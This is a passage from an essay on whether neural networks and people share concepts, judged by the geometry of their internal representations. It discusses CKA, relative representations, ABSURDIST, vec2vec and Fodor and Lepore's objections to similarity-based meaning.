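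Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Greater width raises CKA scores even for unrelated layers. Greater depth also tends to raise the reported score, because researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. A model with 40 layers and one with 24 have 960 pairs to compare, and the best of 960 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 100.

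Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. The score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled searches exceed becomes the threshold *τ*. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\,0\right)$$

where *s* is the original score. If *s* is 0.5 and *τ* is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is only 0.17. A perfect score stays at 1.

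Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only distances between nearby points showed no agreement after correction. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are neighbours but not about how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations.

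If they are right, the evidence from large models supports a weaker theory than Churchland's. Two networks could give "dog" the same neighbours and still place it at quite different distances from everything else. This would not affect Grindrod and colleagues' way of comparing word meanings, which uses only neighbours.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours agree in detail. A picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 varied pictures are the closest 1 per cent, but they may not be very similar to it. A picture of a car might have other vehicles as neighbours in both networks because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, its neighbours in the vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model may be captions about the same make of car.

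Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures. For one vision model and one language model, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Chance can't explain the fall, because the correction for chance is tiny at either size. Larger collections don't lower every score this much, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million. When they counted the closest 1 per cent as neighbours instead of the ten closest items, the score for vision and language stayed stable. So the networks agree about broad kinds of things, but much less about which individual things are most alike.

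They also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend has continued. Among recent models, those that did better on tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic no longer agreed more with vision models. The trend partly continued on two older measures that are closer to predicting text.

In a further test with photographs from 1,000 categories, Koepke and colleagues gave the language models captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement with the vision models, but the gains levelled off by 100 to 250 words. The distance-matrix correlation between vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the level found between two vision models. When the researchers kept just the three strongest directions in each model, the correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. They interpret this as evidence that the two kinds of model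 share a coarse layout but organise the details differently.

Another of their results supports this conclusion less well than the fall in shared neighbours does. For pictures within a single category, the correlation between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the correlation between two vision models. For category averages it was 0.79, which is 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this standard, vision and language models agreed nearly as well about how one dog compares with another as about how dogs compare with cars.

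Poor captions may also hide some of the agreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats a caption as a noisy observation of a scene, because it reflects both the scene and one person's choice of words. Its model splits the measured CKA score into the true agreement and a reliability factor for each kind of data. If these multiply, a true agreement of 0.6 with reliability factors of 0.9 and 0.5 would give a measured score of 0.27. The noise can also change which model scores highest. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million weights agreed with vision models more than any of the study's 7-billion-weight language models did. After correction, it fell behind one family of language models on a set of video clips. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that agreement rises with model performance again if the captions are clean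 and informative enough.

The dispute is mainly about whether vision models agree with language models, which is a harder test than Churchland needs. He wanted to explain how two people with similar senses can share concepts, and the closest parallel is two vision models or two language models. Such pairs agree much more closely. On Koepke and colleagues' photographs, the distance-matrix correlation was about 0.95 between vision models from the same family and 0.82 between those from different families.

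### Language models and their behaviour

Language models also agree about how similar individual words are. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared eight models from several developers on 5,000 common English nouns. They correlated each model's similarities between words with the average similarities in the other seven. The correlation was 0.74, and just over half of a word's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the average of the others. They describe these results as consistent with a common semantic space, and cite *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) among the earlier evidence for one.

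The figure of 0.74 probably overstates how well two individual models agree, because averaging seven models removes many of their peculiarities. The figure also depends on the context in which the words appear. The correlation was about 0.8 when each word appeared in a short fixed prompt, such as a question about its meaning, and 0.57 when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences.

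The study mainly tested how much a model's behaviour reveals about its internal distances. In one task, the model was given a word and chose the two most closely related words from 16 others. Over 313 rounds, each word was compared with every other noun in the list. In the other task, the model listed five words it associated with a given word, and repeated this 126 times. Two words count as similar in behaviour if they lead to similar answers.

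Similarities from the first task correlated with the model's internal similarities at 0.43, and those from the second, free association, at only 0.18. Other models' internal similarities predicted a model's internal similarities better than its own answers did. The free association figure may be low partly because of how similarity was measured, since the answers vary so much that two words often share few of them. The first task did capture something particular to each model, because adding its similarities slightly improved predictions already based on the other models.

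Behaviour and internal distances are related, but we can't infer one directly from the other. It would help to know whether two networks with identical behaviour must have the same internal distances.

### When two networks must agree

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) examine how far separately trained networks agree when they are linear, meaning that each unit outputs just the weighted sum of its inputs. Each item, such as a canary or an oak, has its own input unit, and the network learns to output the item's properties. Two such networks can give the same outputs for every item even if the distances between items in their hidden layers differ. But if both networks use the smallest weights that produce those outputs, the distances must be the same.

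A small example shows why. Suppose a network has to report whether something is an animal (2) or a plant (−2), and whether it is small (0.5) or large (−0.5). Here are two networks that do this perfectly:

| | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Whale | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, −1) |
| Rose | (−1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Oak | (−1, −0.5) | (−0.5, −1) |
| Outgoing weights | 2 and 1 | 4 and 0.5 |

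For the canary, D computes 1 × 2 = 2 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while E computes 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. D and E also produce the same outputs for the other items. But in D the canary is 1 away from the whale and 2 away from the rose, while in E it is 2 away from the whale and 1 away from the rose. The distance-matrix correlation between the two networks is −0.16.

Each item has its own input unit, so its hidden-layer activations equal the weights from that unit. The squares of all the weights add up to 10 in D and 21.25 in E. No network with these outputs can have a total below 10. Any other network with a total of 10 has the same distances between items as D, but its hidden layer may be a rotated or reflected version of D's, so its individual units can respond quite differently.

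Whether training finds an economical solution can depend on a network's starting weights. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, networks that started from small random weights ended up with nearly identical similarities between items, although their individual units differed. Networks that started from large random weights learned the same outputs, but their internal similarities between items differed. Saxe and colleagues speculate that people and monkeys have similar distance matrices because their brains learn in a nearly optimal way from a common environment.

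Behaviour also mirrors internal similarity only in the economical case. If *S*<sub>h</sub> is the table of inner products between the hidden-layer vectors and *S*<sub>y</sub> the corresponding table for the outputs, then

$$S_y = S_h^2$$

when the weights are as small as possible. The same distinctions then appear in both tables, but the outputs exaggerate the strong ones. In D, the difference between animals and plants is twice the difference between small and large things in the hidden layer, and four times in the output. In E, size makes the bigger difference in the hidden layer, although kind makes the bigger difference in the output.

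Real networks are not linear, so these results don't carry over directly to language models. They do make one of Huh and colleagues' suggestions more precise, namely that a preference for simple solutions could produce agreement. Many developers build in such a preference by penalising large weights during training. But the proof also assumes that the networks learn from the same environment. Networks with different experience might each find the simplest solution to a different problem.

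### Does the same behaviour mean the same content?

Networks D and E answer every question about the four items identically, yet on the relative account they have different concepts of a canary. This is a problem for anyone who holds both that behaviour determines content and that distances do. Churchland could reply that brains are efficient enough to avoid such cases, but then people who behave alike would share meanings only because brains happen to be efficient.

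A better reply is that D and E would behave differently as soon as they learned something new. Suppose we teach each network that canaries can catch a certain disease, by adding an output for the disease and changing only the weights that lead to it. Saxe and colleagues show that the new output for any other item *j* is

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{\mathbf{h}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_i\rVert^2}$$

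where **h**<sub>i</sub> is the activation vector for the canary and **h**<sub>j</sub> the one for the other item. In network D this gives 0.6 for the whale and −0.6 for the rose. In network E it gives −0.6 for the whale and 0.6 for the rose. D treats the disease as one that animals catch, and E as one that small things catch.

If two people drew such different conclusions from the same fact, we might well say they had understood "canary" differently all along. This case is stronger than the earlier one of two students who differ only in how fast they learn, because these people differ in what they infer. Churchland therefore has a reason to count internal distances as part of content even when they don't affect present behaviour.

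The reason depends on how the networks learn, because the same distances could lead to other conclusions if learning about the disease also changed the hidden layer. Someone who thinks content depends only on what a system can do now will also say that D and E had the same concept of a canary until the lesson and different ones afterwards. Still, the example suggests a practical test for the relative account. Teaching two people a new fact about canaries and seeing what they conclude about whales and roses may show more about whether they arrange their concepts alike than asking what they already believe.

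## Translating between networks with few or no matched inputs

The canary test only works if we know which state in each network is the response to canaries. The distance-matrix correlation, CKA and the overlap of neighbours also need matched inputs. But if a state's content depends only on its distances to other states, we should be able to tell which states correspond from the distances alone. Churchland expected that this would usually be possible. Later methods test this by translating between networks using only a few matched inputs, or none.

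### Anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace a point's coordinates with its similarities to a fixed set of reference points. They run some matched inputs, the anchors, through both networks. If **a**<sub>1</sub> to **a**<sub>k</sub> are one network's activation vectors for the anchors, the relative representation of a point **x** in that network is

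$$\mathbf{r}(\mathbf{x}) = \left(\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a}_1),\ \cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a}_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{a}_k)\right)$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The result has *k* coordinates however many units the network has.

Suppose the anchors are a tomato and a lime. A two-unit network responds to the tomato with (0.9, 0.2), to the lime with (0.1, 0.7) and to a strawberry with (0.8, 0.3). The strawberry's cosine similarity is 0.99 with the tomato and 0.48 with the lime, so its relative representation is (0.99, 0.48). A three-unit network responds to the tomato with (1.4, 2, 1.3), to the lime with (−1.2, 0.9, 1.5) and to the strawberry with (1, 1.9, 1.4). These activations differ from the first network's, but the strawberry's relative representation is again (0.99, 0.48), because the second network's points are a rotated copy of the first network's,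 scaled up by a factor of three.

Rotating, reflecting or enlarging a space doesn't affect its angles, but shifting it does. If we add 1 to both coordinates of every fruit in the first network, the strawberry's cosine with the lime rises from 0.48 to 0.93. Moschella and colleagues point out that networks commonly centre their activations, which removes most such shifts.

This method combines the absolute and relative accounts of position. It gives both networks a common set of axes, as the absolute account requires, but each axis measures similarity to a particular thing instead of measuring a property such as redness. We know the axes correspond because the same tomato produced the anchor point in each network, so we don't have to know what either point means.

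In one test, Moschella and colleagues used 300 random words as anchors to compare word vectors from FastText and Word2vec. Across about 20,000 words, the two original vectors for a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, while the two relative representations averaged 0.86. With relative representations, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself.

They also joined the first part of one network, which turns an input into an activation vector, to the last part of another, which turns the vector into an answer. The last part had learned to use relative representations, but only those from its own network's first part. On photographs in 20 broad categories, one such combination scored 84 out of 100, compared with 92 for the original network. With 1,000 narrower categories, the combination scored 48, compared with 79 for the original. Joining two networks of equal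 width without anchors scored 6 on the broad categories and less than 1 on the narrower ones.

The method also worked across languages. A classifier that had learned to tell positive product reviews from negative ones in English scored 90 on English reviews, 83 on Spanish and 66 on Japanese. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. Using matching sentences from Wikipedia as anchors worked nearly as well, with scores of 79 on Spanish and 66 on Japanese, so the anchors don't have to resemble the texts being classified.

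The number of anchors matters more. With only the tomato as an anchor, we can't distinguish a point 20 degrees to one side of it from a point 20 degrees to the other. One of the image networks had more dimensions than there were anchors. In the test with broad categories, joining other networks to that network's last part caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 80 to between 53 and 60.

For classification, Moschella and colleagues recommend choosing anchors from every category. Later researchers have mainly tried to use fewer known pairs. Irene Cannistraci and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations* (2023), start with a few anchors and search for more. Valentino Maiorca and colleagues use anchors to estimate a direct transformation from one space to the other, so the last part of a network no longer has to be trained on relative representations.

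### Pairing concepts by distance alone

Twenty years before this work, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) described a program that needs no anchors. Their paper, *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, was partly a reply to Fodor. Suppose John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows they grow from spores. We might say that their concepts of a mushroom are similar because they share most of their beliefs about mushrooms. Fodor objected that the shared beliefs would have to be exactly the same, because if they were only similar, we would have to explain that similarity too.

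Goldstone and Rogosky answer that Joan and John can share a concept if their two concepts correspond, meaning that they play equivalent roles in their own systems. The concepts don't have to be identical. Their program, ABSURDIST, looks for such correspondences using only the distances between concepts within each system.

ABSURDIST has a unit for every possible pairing of a concept in one system with a concept in the other. Each unit's activity starts near 0.5 and can range from 0 to 1. In each round, a pairing gains activity from other pairings that fit with it. For example, the pairing of Joan's "mushroom" with John's gains support from the pairing of Joan's "fungus" with John's if mushroom and fungus are about as far apart in her system as in his. The more similar these two distances are, and the more active the fungus pairing is, the more support the mushroom pairing gets. A pairing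 also loses activity to any pairing that matches one of its concepts with a different concept. After 4,000 rounds, the program accepts every pairing whose activity is above 0.55.

In network A, the distances are 3 from red to orange, 5 from red to blue and 4 from orange to blue. If we match A with an exact copy of itself, the three correct pairings receive support of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.68 in the first round, and the six wrong ones receive 0.47 each. As the correct pairings' lead over the wrong ones grows, they also give one another more support.

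To test ABSURDIST, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random over a plane, copied them, and moved each copy slightly. With 0.3 per cent noise, the program recovered every pair in 92 per cent of runs with 15 points, 74 per cent with five and under half with three. More points create more opportunities for error, but they also give each point a more distinctive set of distances to the others, with 14 distances in a set of 15 points and only two in a set of three. Doubling the noise reduced the success rate for 15 points to 17 per cent, still far above the chance rate of less than one in a trillion.

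The systems don't have to contain the same concepts. When Goldstone and Rogosky gave each system one point that had no good counterpart in the other, the program paired the remaining points and left those two unmatched. It could therefore match Ana's and Ben's concepts of Nebraska even though only Ana has a concept of Guadalajara, as long as the distances between enough of their other concepts are similar in both systems.

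Goldstone and Rogosky also compared absolute and relative position directly. In systems of ten points, the program did better using only distances within each system than using only similarity in coordinates. It did best when it gave both equal weight, because noise that misleads one method often doesn't affect the other. In a noisier test with 15 points, the program matched 31 per cent of them correctly when it started with no known pairs. Starting with one known pair raised this well above 36 per cent, the most it could have reached if the only gain had been that pair itself.

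These simulations effectively answer the claim that similarity within systems can't identify counterparts across them. However, 0.3 per cent noise is tiny compared with the differences between most trained networks. Goldstone and Rogosky also say that ABSURDIST doesn't explain what any concept means. It could match Joan's "mushroom" with John's without connecting either to mushrooms.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) looked for the same effect in real data. They built one space of concepts from a large collection of texts and another from the objects that appear in photographs. They then paired the concepts across the two spaces in thousands of ways, with different numbers of mistakes, and measured how well the distances matched under each pairing. With ten concepts, the correlation between a pairing's accuracy and how well its distances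 matched was 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts and 0.98 with 300.

They suggest that children could use this information to learn some words without anyone pointing to the right object. The words children learn earliest were easier to match than random words, especially in small sets. The study doesn't show that children learn this way, or even that a program could find the right pairing, since 300 concepts can be paired in far too many ways to try them all.

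### Matching colours without their names

Gromov–Wasserstein alignment is a more general way to search for a pairing. It looks for the assignment that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

where *D*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between items *i* and *j* in the first system, *D′*<sub>kl</sub> is the distance between *k* and *l* in the second, and Γ<sub>ik</sub> says how much of item *i* to assign to item *k*. Pairing *i* with *k* and *j* with *l* adds a penalty if the two distances differ.

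Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied this to 93 colours. They used data from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who had rated how different the two colours in each pair looked. They asked the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make the same ratings from the codes that specify colours on a screen. They then removed the labels and searched for the best match between the average human ratings and each model's ratings.

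The method correctly paired 91.4 per cent of the colours between GPT-4 and people with typical vision. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, it correctly paired 11.8 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. The incorrect pairings for GPT-3.5 often matched a colour with a similar one.

The ordinary correlation did not predict these results well, because two sets of distances can correlate fairly well and still differ in ways that prevent a correct match. A standard formula for colour difference correlated with the human ratings at 0.71, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for GPT-3.5. But when Kawakita and colleagues aligned the formula's distances with the human ratings, only 4.3 per cent of the colours matched correctly. The ratings of colour-blind and typical participants correlated at 0.57, and 7.5 per cent of the colours matched.

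The comparison with GPT-4 uses its ratings, not its activation space. A model could learn from texts how people describe colours without arranging its internal states in the same way, and Kawakita and colleagues say the internal arrangement remains unknown. The study is better evidence that colours can have distinctive positions in a set of similarities than that GPT-4 and people have the same internal states.

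### Translating text embeddings

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a whole text into one internal vector, called its embedding. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's even though the two models have processed different texts.

During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while vec2vec learns to make them indistinguishable. vec2vec could succeed at this and still translate the embedding of every text about tennis into a realistic embedding of a text about algebra, so it has to satisfy three further conditions. Encoding an embedding in vec2vec's internal space and decoding it should return the original, and so should translating it into the other model's space and back. The similarities between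 embeddings should also stay the same after translation, which is close to Churchland's relative account. For one pair of models, the method failed when Jha and colleagues dropped either the condition on similarities or the one on translating back and forth.

They trained each translator on embeddings of a million passages from each model. They then translated the embeddings of new texts and searched for the right text among 8,192 candidates. Between models from different families, the closest candidate was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Methods that pair points directly, including Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, found almost none of the right texts, even though they were given embeddings of the same texts from both models.

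The translations also preserved some of the texts' content. Another program could recover information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of emails, given only their translated embeddings. The researchers also identified a disease from the translated embedding of a medical record, although the disease's name never appeared in the translator's training texts.

The method has limits. On medical records, the share of correct matches between models from different families ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. For translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, the share ranged from almost zero to 72 per cent. With 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million, only 1 per cent of matches were correct, but with 50,000, 81 per cent were.

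Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only three of 15 attempts succeeded. Jha and colleagues used the best of several attempts in their main results, but someone with no matched texts would need another way to recognise a successful attempt.

### From captions to pictures

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, extended translation without matched inputs to pictures and text. Their method, GeoWarP, first divides the pictures and the captions separately into 30 clusters. It pairs picture clusters with caption clusters so that the two arrangements match as closely as possible, repeats this with different samples, and averages the results. It then alternates between pairing individual pictures with captions and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs.

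Starting with clusters makes sense because evidence suggests that vision and language models agree mainly about broad kinds of things. On average, 15 per cent of the candidate captions were closer to a translated picture than its own caption was, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. An earlier method scored 22 per cent, and vec2vec did little better than guessing. CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pictures and captions, scored 0.06 per cent.

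GeoWarP therefore often finds the right kind of scene but rarely the right caption. This is enough for some purposes. Schnaus and colleagues used the translations to sort photographs into ten categories and got 47 per cent right on average, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The method still worked when the pictures and captions came from different collections, so that no picture had a true caption, although the average error rose from 15 to 24 per cent.

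A few matched pairs helped a great deal. For one combination of models, GeoWarP's error with up to 20 pairs was at most one-fourteenth of the best competing method's. Most competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to equal GeoWarP's performance with no pairs. Goldstone and Rogosky found the same benefit in their simulations, where one known pair helped the program match many others.

GeoWarP works better when the two spaces are already more similar, as measured by CKA. But computing CKA requires matched inputs, so we can't use it to predict whether translation without them will succeed. Schnaus and colleagues call this an open problem.

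### When several pairings fit equally well

Distances alone can't determine a pairing if the points form a symmetrical pattern. Suppose red is 5 away from both orange and blue, which are 6 away from each other. If we exchange orange and blue, every distance stays the same, so we can't use the distances to tell which is which. If all three distances were equal, all six possible pairings would fit perfectly.

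Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove that any relabelling that leaves all of a system's distances unchanged also leaves the fit of a pairing unchanged, so no search can distinguish the original pairing from the relabelled one. Their main example is a set of nine evenly spaced hues on a colour circle. Turning the circle to any of nine positions, with or without flipping it over, gives 18 equally good pairings. One known pair would reduce these to two, and a second would leave one.

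Giving the computer 64 times as many attempts did not help it match the nine hues. Adding more hues around the same circle does not help either, because the larger set is just as symmetrical. Varying the colours' saturation and brightness helps because it breaks the symmetry.

Xu and Kanan tested this advice on 93 sets of activations from 12 vision models. They split the units in each set into two halves and tried to match the colours between the halves. Their attempts produced seriously wrong pairings 75 per cent of the time with the nine evenly spaced hues, but only 2 per cent of the time with nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry. The models were the same in both cases, so a failure to match two networks may be due to the inputs rather than a difference between the networks.

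Symmetry also helps to explain why some spaces are easier to match than others. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) joined parts of image classifiers by searching for the rotation that best aligned their clouds of points. They ran the search from 50 random starting points and kept the best fit. On handwritten digits, the joined networks were 96.6 per cent accurate without any matched inputs and 96.8 per cent accurate with 1,024. On photographs in 100 categories, the figures were 31.2 and 34.5 per cent. Each pair of classifiers had the same design and training data, which made the task easier. For word vectors and CLIP, the method often still needed matched inputs. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that it works better on spaces with less symmetry.

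### When the best fit is wrong

A pairing can fit better than every other and still be wrong, which Roads and Love call a misleading mapping. For example, if texts described foxes the way photographs show rabbits, and rabbits the way photographs show foxes, the best match would pair the word "fox" with pictures of rabbits. They found that misleading mappings became rarer as they added concepts. The remaining mistakes tended to be mild, because swapping two fruits worsens the fit much less than swapping a fruit with a musical instrument.

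Networks A and C, whose triangles differ only in having orange and blue exchanged, are an extreme example. If we add up the squared differences between corresponding distances, the six possible pairings score as follows:

| Partners in C for A's red, orange and blue | Squared differences |
|---|---|
| Red, blue, orange | 0 |
| Orange, blue, red | 2 |
| Blue, red, orange | 2 |
| Orange, red, blue | 6 |
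| Blue, orange, red | 6 |
| Red, orange, blue | 8 |

The best match swaps orange and blue, and the correct pairing, each colour with itself, is the worst of all six. Knowing one pair isn't always enough to correct this. If we pair blue with blue, the best remaining option pairs red with orange, so we need two known pairs to get the right answer.

The translation is wrong despite its perfect score, and a better search would only find the same answer. Methods such as vec2vec succeed because models trained on similar material rarely swap the positions of two things in this way. That regularity comes from how the models learn and doesn't follow from the geometry.

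### The inverted spectrum

A similar problem arises for human experience. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both people would still call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, so neither would notice the difference. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum.

The inversion stays hidden only if it leaves all the similarities between colours unchanged. Otherwise the two people would disagree about which colours look most alike. The triangle in which red is equally far from orange and blue allows a hidden inversion, because swapping orange and blue changes no distances. Even with matched inputs, the distance-matrix correlation between the original and the swapped version is 1. On the relative account, there is therefore no difference between the two people.

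A defender of the account could accept this and say that colours have no character beyond their relations to one another. Someone who finds Locke's story possible will think the account leaves out what differs between the two people. But the dispute may be about experience rather than content, since both people's states could represent the violet as blue even if it looked different to each of them.

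Human colour similarity doesn't seem to be perfectly symmetrical, however. Xu and Kanan found that rotating the circle of nine hues barely changed the distances in a standard geometric model of colour, but substantially changed the distances in people's judgements. With enough attempts, the computer matched the human judgements every time. If one person's hues were rotated relative to another's, and each judged similarity by how the colours looked to them, the two would disagree about some similarities.

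This evidence makes a hidden inversion less plausible, but it can't rule one out. Someone could insist that two people who make the same judgements have different experiences, and no comparison of distances could test that. Networks A and C are easier to tell apart. Red is closer to orange than to blue in A, but closer to blue in C, so we could discover the exchange by testing which colour each network treats as more like red. We would still have to know which of C's states is its response to blue things, and we can't learn that from the distances between C's states.

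## What connects a position to what it means

We can't identify which of network C's states is its response to blue things from distances alone, so something else has to connect that state to the colour blue. Fodor and Lepore's more basic objection is that even a perfect measure of how similar two people's concepts are would probably be useless to a theory of meaning. The four jobs they set for such a theory require concepts with the same content, not just similar content.

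### Why similar isn't good enough

The sentence "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. An ordinary theory of meaning gets this result by assigning a man to "Nixon" and the property of being dead to "is dead". A theory based on similarity could presumably assign "is dead" only a range of properties that resemble being dead. One of these is lying in a coma on one's deathbed, so the sentence could come out true while Nixon was still alive. It wouldn't help to count a sentence as roughly true if its subject is similar to the things its predicate describes. Dogs are similar to cats, but Fodor and Lepore point out that it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

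Similarity also gets lost when we combine words. We understand "brown dog" and "brown cat" because "brown" contributes the same meaning to both. Whatever is part of a word's meaning is also part of the meaning of any sentence that contains the word. Similarity doesn't carry over in this way. "Cat" is close in meaning to "leopard" in a sentence about a leopard on a mat, because cats and leopards are both felines. "Leopard" is close in meaning to "explosion" in a sentence about damage from an explosion, because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" has nothing in common with the sentence about the explosion.

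A theory of translation can't list every sentence, because a language has infinitely many. It has to list pairs of words and give rules for building sentences from them. Even if the translations are inexact, as most are, these rules work only if the meaning of a sentence depends in a regular way on the meanings of its words. Similarity therefore can't support a theory of translation if it fails for "brown dog".

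Explaining action raises a different problem. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as similar to real ones as possible, but someone who wants a diamond has no reason to visit a shop that sells only imitations. A landscape with a tiger in it can look very much like one without, and Fodor and Lepore remark that telling such situations apart is a large part of what minds are for. Their general point, which is close to Goodman's, is that merely similar things are alike in some respect, and a different respect may be the one that matters.

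They expect Churchland to answer that his proposal is more radical than they realise, because he wants to replace the traditional problems about meaning as well as their solutions. They see no reason to give up familiar problems for new ones that nobody can yet list.

Shea replies on behalf of the holist that identical contents are still possible, even if rare, so it still makes sense to call contents similar. But this doesn't answer the four arguments, which are about whether similarity can serve the practical purposes of a theory of meaning.

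### Correspondence instead of similarity

Goldstone and Rogosky propose a relation between concepts, correspondence, that is weaker than identity but stronger than similarity. Two concepts correspond if they play equivalent roles in their own systems. John's concept of an alligator is similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John also has a concept of a crocodile, and its role in his system is closer to the role Joan's plays in hers. In their view, correspondence is enough to explain how two people can hold a conversation, and how one person can keep a concept while learning more about the thing it represents.

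Correspondence works best for translation. A bilingual speaker could rate how similar "cat", "dog", "lion", "shark" and "tortoise" are to one another, and then do the same for "Katze", "Hund", "Löwe", "Hai" and "Schildkröte". ABSURDIST, a matching program, could in principle pair the words using only these ratings. This would produce the word pairs that a theory of translation needs. Each word gets only one partner, so "cat" can't be paired with both "Katze" and "leopard".

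One-to-one pairing doesn't work well when languages divide things up differently. Goldstone and Rogosky cite the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who observed that "mutton" doesn't cover live sheep because English has the word "sheep" for them. French uses "mouton" for both the animal and the meat, so one-to-one pairing leaves one of the English words unmatched, while a human translator uses "mouton" for both.

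Correspondence also handles explanations of action well, because these mostly require concepts to be the same within one person. When a woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry, her desire and her belief have to involve the same concept of staying dry, but we don't have to compare her concept with anyone else's. To generalise about people who want to stay dry, we only need each of them to have a concept that plays this role. The jeweller's concept of a diamond corresponds to the customer's concept of a diamond, even if the customer's concept of an imitation is very similar.

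This assumes that a brain uses the same state, or part of a state, whenever the same concept is involved. Fodor and Lepore doubt it, because they know of no evidence that the thoughts "that's red" and "I have decided to paint the cat red" share any part of a brain state. The doubt also affects compositionality. Matching the words of two systems tells us how to match their phrases only if both systems build phrases from words in corresponding ways. The concepts in ABSURDIST have no parts and never combine, and Shea concedes that the cluster theory doesn't make networks fully compositional either. So correspondence is compatible with compositionality but doesn't explain it.

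Truth conditions are the hardest of the four. Correspondence prevents the slide from death to coma, because Joan's "dead" pairs with John's "dead" and not with his "comatose". But it doesn't determine what either word is true of. Goldstone and Rogosky retell a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid people there call "water" isn't H₂O. Someone on Earth and an exact double on the other planet have concepts of water with identical roles, so the two concepts correspond perfectly. Yet according to Putnam, the concepts are about different liquids, and a sentence that is true of one liquid may be false of the other.

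Some representations may be more or less accurate without being strictly true or false. In *Anxiety about the internal*, a blog post on the kind of representation that neuroscientists study, Anne Jaap Jacobson objects that similarity can't set conditions for a state to be simply true or false. A commenter replies that it can set conditions for accuracy. A toddler's blocky toy aeroplane is a less accurate model than a hobbyist's, but there is no degree of accuracy at which a model stops being false and becomes true. This idea of accuracy fits many of Churchland's examples. If a point in the face space has a nose width of 0.8 and the nose is really 0.7, the state is slightly inaccurate. The idea fits "Nixon is dead" much less well. Accuracy also requires a target, as the commenter notes, since we can't judge the toy without knowing which aeroplane it models. The distances between a network's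 points don't determine what the target is.

### One misplaced tile

Philosophers have proposed several ways of connecting points in activation space to the world, and the proposals differ over what a state represents when the network makes a mistake. Suppose network A sorts tiles by colour. Its typical responses are still (0, 0) for red, (3, 0) for orange and (3, 4) for blue, and the distances between them match how different the three colours look. A new tile is a reddish orange, two-thirds of the way from red to orange. The network responds with (1, 0), which is only a third of the way, and sorts the tile as red. What does the state (1, 0) represent?

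On Churchland's later account, what the point represents depends on both its relative position and its causes. The point is near red but on the orange side, so it represents a slightly orange red. The tile is more orange than that, so the state is inaccurate to some degree. But if this tile produces (1, 0) every time, its colour is also a regular cause of that state, and someone could say that (1, 0) represents the tile's colour correctly. To count the response as a mistake, Churchland needs a rule about which causes matter.

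Shea supplies one. We take the training samples that the network sorts correctly and see how their points cluster. For each cluster, we look for a property that its samples share and that distinguishes them from those in other clusters. The property must also be relevant, as a cause or as a constituent, to the properties that the network's outputs represent. When a sample produces a point in the cluster, the network represents the sample as having that property. The samples around (0, 0) share the property of being red, so the network represents the new tile as red, which is false.

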